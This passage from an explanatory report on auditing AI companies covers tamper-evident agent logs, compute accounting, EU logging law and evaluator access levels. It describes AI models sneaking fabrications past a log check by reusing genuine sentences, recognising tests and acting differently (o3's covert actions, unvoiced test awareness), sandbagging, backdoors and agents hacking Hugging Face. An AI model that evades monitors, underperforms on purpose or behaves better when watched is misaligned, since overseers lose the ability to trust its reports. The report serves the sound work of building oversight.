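| Comparison with an outside record | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Gemini's 85% detection rate overstates its ability to tell altered records from clean ones, because it also flagged two in five clean records. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy with both versions side by side. Cruder forgeries would be easier to spot. Newer models may also do better on rewritten passages, but a well-made omission leaves no altered text for them to detect.

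Given the record, the three models correctly identified the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when given only the final code. Each model also had to quote the passages it relied on and say whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. The share they called corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses an AI model to read logs should therefore not let the model decide which parts of the logs to trust.

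The outside record in the last row is a *ledger* that a separate program keeps at the two points a harness cannot bypass. It saves every request to the model and every reply, and it logs every program that starts and every file that changes on the computer. A short script then compares the ledger with the harness's record, marking entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the record as inventions or rewrites.

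The researchers fixed the rules for this comparison before the 84 runs, so they could not have fitted them to the results. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no false content in the 84 clean records. It did report omissions in 15 of the clean records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations but, under the exemptions chosen in advance, also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. After the researchers added exemptions, the test flagged only one clean record. Auditors should expect to make similar adjustments for any new log format.

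Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to get fabrications past the check. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text, but succeeded in all 35 in which it repeated a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line fix closed that gap, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. In another test, the harness falsely reported to the model that a failing software test had passed, and the false report entered the ledger too. The computer's side of the ledger had logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

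These runs lasted at most seven minutes each, and the method assumes that the ledger's operator is honest. In an audit, the operator may be the auditee. To address this, the researchers checked the ledger against the model provider's stored copies, which the operator cannot change. All 708 model calls from the 84 runs matched exactly. This check would work well for auditing a company that rents its model from someone else, but not for auditing OpenAI's use of its own models, because OpenAI would be both the provider and the auditee.

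A logging program separate from the agent has to record every route the agent can use. In Dai and colleagues' 84 runs, the agent's only connection to the outside passed through the logging program. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, puts separate recording programs at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each program numbers what passes through it. If the numbers skip from 416 to 418, the auditor knows that an entry is missing. An agent that numbered its own entries could leave one out without creating a gap. The numbering also can't reveal anything the agent does through a route outside those five points.

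### How financial auditors look for omissions

Financial auditors have long compared two records in both directions. The international auditing standards distinguish *occurrence*, meaning that recorded events happened, from *completeness*, meaning that every event was recorded. To test the occurrence of sales, an auditor picks entries from the company's books and looks for the delivery notes behind them. To test completeness, the auditor picks delivery notes from the warehouse and looks for each one in the books, because checking entries already in the books can't reveal a sale that was never entered.

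The auditor chooses which direction to trace records based on what the company would be tempted to misreport. Companies that want to look profitable may invent sales and leave out debts. An AI company might similarly overstate how many safety tests it ran and leave out incidents. The auditor should trace the reported tests back to their raw outputs, and trace incidents from outside sources, such as customer complaints, to the company's incident register.

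Auditors also ask third parties to confirm what the company says, most often by asking its bank how much money the company has on deposit. The bank's answer is valuable because the company did not write it, and it loses that value if the company handles it before the auditor receives it.

The German payments company Wirecard shows how this can fail. By 2020 it claimed to have $2.1 billion in the Philippines. According to Fortune (2020), a special investigation by the accounting firm KPMG could not confirm that this money had ever existed. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had seen account statements, but the Philippine banks later told EY that they were spurious.

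In earlier years the money was supposedly at OCBC Bank in Singapore, in accounts run by a trustee. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check directly with the bank, but relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither the trustee nor Wirecard had ever had an escrow account there.

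EY came close to discovering the problem in 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). When a reply from the trustee, Citadelle, did not match Wirecard's figures, Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. That same day, Citadelle emailed Wirecard to confirm that it held €150 million. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told the court in Munich that in later years he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the date for the verdict in the trial of the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants.

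EY's defence was that "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud." That can be true when several outside parties lie together, but it is less convincing for the years in which EY did not ask the bank, which could have answered in one letter. American rules have since become more explicit. In 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, replaced its standard on confirmations. The notice on Justia (2023) states that auditors should perform confirmation procedures for cash held by third parties. The new standard covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

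An AI auditor can make EY's mistake too. If a developer says how much rented computing power it used, the auditor should get the bill directly from the cloud provider, because a PDF that the developer forwards is still the developer's own evidence.

### Accounting for uranium

Nuclear inspectors have to establish that nobody has secretly removed material from a plant, and they cannot do this by looking for a record of the theft. They compare what should be there with what is there. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, calls the difference *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

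MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

A plant that makes uranium fuel might start the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receive 5,000 kg and ship 4,800 kg. Its books would then show 1,200 kg in stock. If staff measure the stock and find 1,190 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1,200 − 1,190 = 10 kg.

At a site that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, any result other than zero signals a problem. A plant that processes powders and liquids never balances exactly, because every measurement has error and material sticks to the pipes. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for fabricating uranium fuel is 0.3%. For the 5,000 kg that came in, that is 15 kg, so a gap of 10 kg is unremarkable. A gap of 50 kg, more than three times the expected uncertainty, would need an explanation.

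A thief could take 10 kg a year and stay within the margin each time, so inspectors also add up MUF over several periods. After ten years the thief would have taken 100 kg, while random errors would have partly cancelled out. If the yearly errors were independent, the uncertainty of the total would be 15 × √10, or about 47 kg, and the loss would begin to stand out from measurement error.

Inspectors check the operator's figures, because the method would be weak without such checks. They examine the plant's records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time when they are away. They also compare what the sender and receiver report for each delivery. If the sender declares 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the accounts list the 5 kg difference under its own heading, and the sender and receiver would both have to misreport to hide it.

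### Accounting for computing power

Several researchers have proposed a similar balance for AI, called *compute accounting*, which accounts for computation measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove that it has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size. The developer would show that none of its declared workloads was part of such a training run, and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres.

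Suppose a company's chips could have performed 4 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. The company declares 2 × 10²⁵ for answering customers and 1 × 10²⁵ for training one model. That leaves 1 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained, enough for a second training run as large as the declared one.

The company may have an innocent explanation for the gap. To save memory, chips often repeat some calculations during training instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations that took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Repeated calculations on that scale would account for half the gap. But if the auditor accepts this explanation without checking it, a company that had not repeated any calculations could use it to hide 0.5 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations. The proposed remedy is to re-run parts of the declared work.

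Idle chips cause a similar difficulty, since unused capacity looks the same in this sum as secret use. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a measurement of how hard the chips worked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests meters in the chips that count clock cycles or something similar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests sensors outside the chips. One version of its proposal credits each declared workload only with what it would have needed if run efficiently, so a company could not explain away a gap by saying that its software was slow.

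Computing is harder to account for than uranium in one respect. Uranium can still be weighed at the end of the year, but computing can only be measured as it happens, so the meters must be in place beforehand. An auditor who arrives later has to rely on electricity bills, cloud invoices and the data centre's scheduling logs, which the company writes itself.

The balance also covers only the chips that the auditor knows about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for undeclared chips by their electricity use on the national grid, but it excludes sites that generate their own power. For an audit of a single company, a more practical start would be to compare its list of chips with its suppliers' sales records.

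Compute accounting could reveal a large model that the company had left off its inventory, but not a discarded safety test. Running 1,000 health questions through a chatbot takes so little computation that it would fall within the margin of error. Auditors would need a log of model calls to find such a test.

### What EU law requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying when a system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

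*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The input data need not be logged when a search finds no match. This protects passers-by, but an auditor may be unable to tell from the logs how often the system failed to recognise someone it should have.

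An amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed these duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply as follows:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
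| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

Article 12 does not require a second writer, a hash chain or any test of completeness. A provider could comply with a log that its own software writes and that its own staff can edit. Many agents will also fall outside the article, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for.

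Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. When Zhao and colleagues checked in September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. They were able to read a draft on agents' identities and permissions from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. That draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet the draft's requirements without showing whether the claim about approved emails is true.

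### Cost and privacy

Measurements so far suggest that keeping a second record of everything an agent does adds only modest direct overhead, which weakens any objection from companies that it will be slow and expensive. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which few people would notice in an agent that takes seconds to produce each answer. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, though their storage method raised this to 2.78 times. Each log format also needs comparison rules that someone has to write and maintain, but Dai and colleagues' rules were only 15 to 26 lines long.

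Designers face a harder choice when the recording system fails. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines this choice for the component that decides whether an agent may take an action. If the component returns "allow" and the record of that decision is then lost, the action goes ahead without evidence. The component can instead wait until the record is safely stored, but then a full disk or a broken connection stops the agent. Several published designs let the agent continue when recording fails. This is convenient, but records are then most likely to be missing when the system is under strain, which is also when an investigator is most likely to want them.

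Whether an agent should pause when logging fails depends on the action. A firm can let its agent wait ten minutes before sending a contract to an outsider. An agent that helps dispatch ambulances should probably keep working, and its operator should then report the gap in the log. In either case, the auditor needs to know in advance which rule applies.

The privacy objection is stronger. Dai and colleagues' ledger stores every request to the model and every reply. For a public chatbot, another organisation would hold a second copy of millions of private conversations, which thieves could try to steal or a court could order it to disclose.

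An independent record can often contain much less. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs and limiting who can see them and for how long. To check the claim about approved emails, the gateway could store the time, the sending program, whether the recipient was outside the firm, and fingerprints of the address and the attachment. The auditor could match these to grants without reading the emails. The gateway and the authorization server would have to compute the address fingerprints with a shared secret key, because anyone could identify addresses from ordinary hashes by hashing a list of known addresses and looking for matches.

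An auditor can use a record this minimal to answer only the questions that somebody thought of beforehand. If the firm later learns that its agent has been insulting customers, the fingerprints will not show what the agent wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a compromise in which the contents of each entry are encrypted and the operator can disclose individual events. An auditor could then check the fingerprints of all the emails and read only a random sample, plus any in dispute. For this to work, the auditor must choose the sample, and the operator must not be able to avoid disclosing an entry by losing its key. One solution is to split the key between the operator and a third party and to count every entry that nobody can open as missing.

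## How much access a conclusion needs

The access an auditor needs depends on what it wants to conclude. Anyone with an account can show that a chatbot sometimes insults people, because one insulting answer is enough. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, because a model that fails a test may have refused, guessed badly or detected that it was being tested. The table pairs some conclusions with the least access that could support them.

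| Conclusion | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|
| The system has given a harmful answer | Ordinary use of the product |
| Harmful answers are rarer than a stated rate | Many answers to questions that resemble real ones |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Versions without safeguards, and the means to train them further |
| The model behaves no better in tests than in real use | Records of real use, or a view of the model's internal activity |
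| The company followed its own release procedure | Documents, and interviews with the people who made the decision |
| The company has no undisclosed large model | Records of all its computing |

### What black-box sampling can show

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 test questions and gets no dangerous answer. The true rate of dangerous answers may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

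(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 1,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.3%. Within that bound, a service that answers ten million questions a day could still give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean answers.

Repeated questions weaken the result. An auditor who asks 100 questions ten times each gets 1,000 answers. If the model always treats a given question the same way, those answers count as only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

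The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for a wording that works instead of drawing questions at random. A model with a backdoor, meaning a hidden reaction to a secret phrase, could pass millions of ordinary trials and still misbehave every time someone types the phrase. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

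### Tests that the subject recognises

The 3/*n* bound fails if the trials do not resemble real use, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators used to measure exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

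A thousand clean laboratory tests would have put the failure rate below 0.3%, although cars with this software routinely broke the limit on the road. More laboratory tests would only have made that wrong estimate more precise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical problems until September 2015, when it admitted cheating after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. Computer scientists later found the test-recognising code in the engine software, so white-box access would have offered another way to catch the cheating.

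AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

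These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, and the models may notice less when nobody asks. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and the real conversations they used came from public collections that may not match any one company's traffic.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions. When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider who saw only the unedited runs in the first comparison would have reported about half the rate that o3 showed with those passages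 removed. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. The effect probably varies between models and tests, so an auditor cannot correct for it by adding a standard amount to the score.

An auditor who reads a model's written reasoning will also miss some cases where the model suspects it is being tested. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview voiced awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed unvoiced awareness 6.5% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. The models therefore represent the difference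 internally, though they may not act on it.

Auditors can make a test more realistic by using real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a technique from OpenAI researchers, who remove the last answer from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. But when Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how test-like it seemed. An outside auditor also needs the company's user data to use this technique, so a realistic black-box test may require much more than black-box access.

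### What white-box access adds

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors needed to see inside models, partly because sampling often misses backdoors and jailbreaks. Charnock and colleagues later made a more specific case, citing experiments from 2025 in which researchers altered a model's internal activity or trained it further and found dangerous abilities that questions and answers alone had missed. White-box methods also helped to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. However, the researchers worked on models with public weights, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

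Further training, or *fine-tuning*, can help show whether a model does badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because it is unwilling to answer. Suppose a model scores 20% on a virology test. The auditor first repeats the test on a version without safety training, to rule out refusals. If the score stays at 20%, the auditor trains that version on correct answers to some of the questions and tests it on the rest. A jump to 70% would suggest that the model already had most of the knowledge, provided the training answers did not reveal the others. If the score barely changes, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability, though other training might have raised the score more.

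A model's internal activity is useful when the auditor suspects that the model recognises the test. Researchers can compare the activity for prompts that look like tests with the activity for similar prompts that look real, and use the difference as a rough signal of test awareness. They can then suppress that signal while the model runs (a technique called *steering*) and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

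Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune it. More generally, Apollo asks for *access parity*, meaning that outside evaluators get whatever kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, if a company uses steering in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should be able to use it too.

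Apollo does this kind of evaluation for AI companies, so it has an interest in deeper access. It gives no figures for its claim that training suppresses warning signs in internal activity less easily than in a model's answers, but the argument for parity does not depend on that claim. If a company steers its model because it doubts the plain test, it cannot reasonably expect outsiders to rely on that test. The auditor should still report steered results separately, because users will not interact with the steered model and suppressing one signal may disturb others. Steered results are most useful for estimating how much test awareness affected the ordinary results.

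### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a phrase in the Code.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
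| Model | Black-box: answers and written reasoning, including from earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training; filters can be switched off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, sampling settings, word probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box: adds all internal activity, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of safeguards, company statements about its own tests | Adds detailed test methods and tool configurations | Adds full internal test reports, dataset contents and filter thresholds |
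| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Phrase in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

This is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and they expect it to change. Even AL1 requires more than some evaluators have had. The Code's figure for most evaluations is twenty business days, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

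Charnock and colleagues place a full view of internal activity in AL3, beyond the state of the art, because outsiders had not yet tried it on closed models. Apollo wants regulators to treat it as part of the state of the art for tests of deception. They disagree partly because they define the term differently. Charnock and colleagues looked mainly at the access that companies had already granted, while Apollo looked at the access that the best known methods require. Apollo's definition makes more sense for a claim that a model isn't hiding something, because an auditor who can't see the model's internal activity may be unable to test that claim. AL1 may be enough for a minor update to a model that auditors have already examined closely.

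Researchers also define the labels differently. Brundage and colleagues include scores for possible next words in their lowest assurance level, which they describe as black-box, while Charnock and colleagues count such scores as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe the access that an evaluator of dangerous capabilities receives. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions, including those about the whole company. The last row of the table updates Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 estimates based on this autumn's pilots.

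| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | API access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and samples of training logs; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
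| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API tests gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
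| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Feasible now? | Yes | In part | Not yet | No |

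At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it cannot test through the API. At AAL-2, it bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but still assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it. The auditor tries to catch deliberate deception only at AAL-3 and above. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty", and they give a single estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4 together.

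The example for AAL-1 is weaker than it sounds. The auditor would report "no evidence" that a system can help with cyberattacks whether the system lacked the ability or was sandbagging. AAL-2 includes investigating sandbagging with access to model internals.

In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, again with large investments. Outside teams have since started working inside AI companies. Some have terms close to AAL-2 in length and depth, but their work is much narrower in scope. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of one set of OpenAI's alignment tests.

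A single grade for the whole audit can also mislead. An auditor might have years of computing records, enough for AAL-3, but only API access for testing deception. Giving each conclusion its own level would be more accurate.

### People, documents, computing power and time

An auditor checking whether managers read the safety report before they approved a release needs the approval record and the chance to ask the people who signed it what they had seen. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor can better judge how far to trust a company's documents after learning how the company produces them and what incentives their writers had.

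Sometimes the auditee does not have the documents an auditor needs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish *upstream* information about how a developer built a model from *downstream* information about what happens when people use it. A hospital that buys an AI system usually has little upstream information, and the developer may know little about the hospital. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for records, the agency could not supply credible and complete data in time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share upstream information with auditors of systems built on their models.

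Computing power determines how many trials an auditor can run, and under the 3/*n* rule, a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. If one trial of an agent costs $5, 1,000 trials cost $5,000 and, if all are clean, give a bound of 0.3%. A bound of 0.03% takes 10,000 clean trials and costs $50,000. The auditor also needs permission to send that many requests, since ordinary customers face rate limits.

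Time matters partly because evaluators have to build and debug their tests. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new methods or rerun tests that broke. More of one resource seems to make up for less of another only within limits. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples for the same precision. But a backdoor is very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data, and extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week.

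An audit can also start too late. Evaluators have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the events that led OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, because they occurred much earlier in development.

These problems have led to proposals for *embedded assessments*, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the on-site inspections common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The paper recommends that evaluators have the same access as senior alignment researchers or staff who do similar risk assessments, and that they work continuously and publish detailed reports at least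 every three months. It also recommends that the company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluators.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving it to a METR team in October. OpenAI signed up four groups in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet that promise.

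The dispute is hard to settle because "employee-like" is vague. A new engineer and a head of research are both employees, but they can see very different things. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. The wording in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is easier to check because an auditor can compare its own permissions with those of a named group of staff.

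### When a company refuses access

Financial auditors have rules for clients who withhold evidence. ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, separates the auditor who finds that the accounts are wrong from the auditor who cannot find out. In the latter case, the opinion depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

- If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*. It states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of whatever it could not check.
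- If the possible errors are material and could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, which means that it reaches no conclusion.

An *adverse opinion*, by contrast, requires evidence that the accounts are wrong throughout. When managers impose the restriction, the auditor must first ask them to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor must normally tell the board and try to get the evidence some other way. If that fails and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns where the law and practical circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaims. Under the American standard, AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client significantly restricts the audit.

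The same rules would work for AI. If a company lets an auditor examine everything except one product's incident register, the auditor could give a qualified opinion on the company's handling of incidents, with an exception for that product. If the company claims that its model has no hidden dangerous abilities, but refuses to provide versions without safeguards or any view of the model's internals, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on that claim. It should give an adverse opinion only if it has seen evidence that the claim is false. BDO's "negative" overall opinion on X blurred the difference between a disclaimer and an adverse opinion, because it was based on gaps in the evidence.

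Brundage and colleagues go further by asking auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite both accounting standards as precedents. Under those standards, an auditor may treat a refusal as a warning sign but may not conclude from it that the hidden facts are bad. The accountants' approach seems better for the audit report, because a company may refuse for a bad reason and still have nothing to hide. The auditor can list each refused request with the company's explanation so that customers and regulators can draw their own inferences.

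Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to settle disputes over what evidence an audit needs. The auditor lists the evidence it needs before testing. A company that objects must propose an alternative, and if the two cannot agree, an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the evidence is still insufficient, they want that to count as a valid result, much like Zhao and colleagues' "undecidable" verdict, so that a company cannot improve its outcome by withholding information.

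A disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion, discourages a company from withholding access only if it has consequences for the company. American securities regulators generally do not accept a listed company's accounts with a disclaimer, so a company that shuts out its auditor soon has a serious problem. An AI developer faces no such general rule, and could respond to a disclaimer by pointing out that the auditor found nothing wrong.

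A pilot at OpenAI may soon provide an example. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the work, and that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding as a result. But OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what Apollo could not examine.

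### Security, cost and delay

Developers' most serious objection to deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues accept that the risks are real. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and being able to fine-tune a model or study its filters would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. An auditor who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Anthropic similarly says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors.

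Most of these risks have known remedies. Evaluators can run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under supervision. The next section describes more technical protections. Companies can also vet evaluators, limit what they take away, and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. These measures protect files better than know-how, because evaluators will remember the training methods they learn about. Companies already accept that risk with employees who leave for rivals, but they can reasonably ask evaluators for longer waiting periods in return for deeper access.

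Some companies may also fear what an evaluator will find, but clear procedures are a better response to that fear than refusing an audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that discovering improprieties could harm a company's reputation or create legal risks, and suggests agreeing in advance how to handle publication, redactions and legal demands for documents. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive details, and the evaluator would state whether any removal affected the conclusions.

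Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. One company's share, about $200 million a year, would pay for more than 300 audits at the top of the AAL-1 range. A small developer could struggle to pay for even one, which is a reason to match the level of access to the risk. Developers may be shorter of expert time than money, because their experts have to set up the access and answer questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this work but not eliminate it.

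Delay is harder to dismiss, because twenty business days is a long time for a company racing its competitors. The model may also change during the evaluation, so the company may release a version the auditor has not tested. If the company shortens the evaluation, the auditor has to settle for a weaker conclusion. Embedded evaluators can avoid part of this trade-off by starting during training and having their tools and permissions ready when the final checkpoint arrives. They would still have to repeat the tests that depend on that checkpoint, and the company would have to wait for those results or release the model without them.

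## Checking claims about secret models and data

Testing a secret model with secret questions requires putting both on the same computer. If the auditor sends its questions to the developer's API, the developer receives them in plain text and could train on them. If the developer gives the auditor its weights instead, a thief could steal them by breaking into the auditor's systems. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes external evaluations have historically forced either the auditor or the developer to take one of these risks.

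Developers and evaluators both have good reasons not to share their models and test questions with each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so it could keep its benchmark secret. Some questions, such as those about making pathogens, are also dangerous, and the people who write them would not want copies to circulate.

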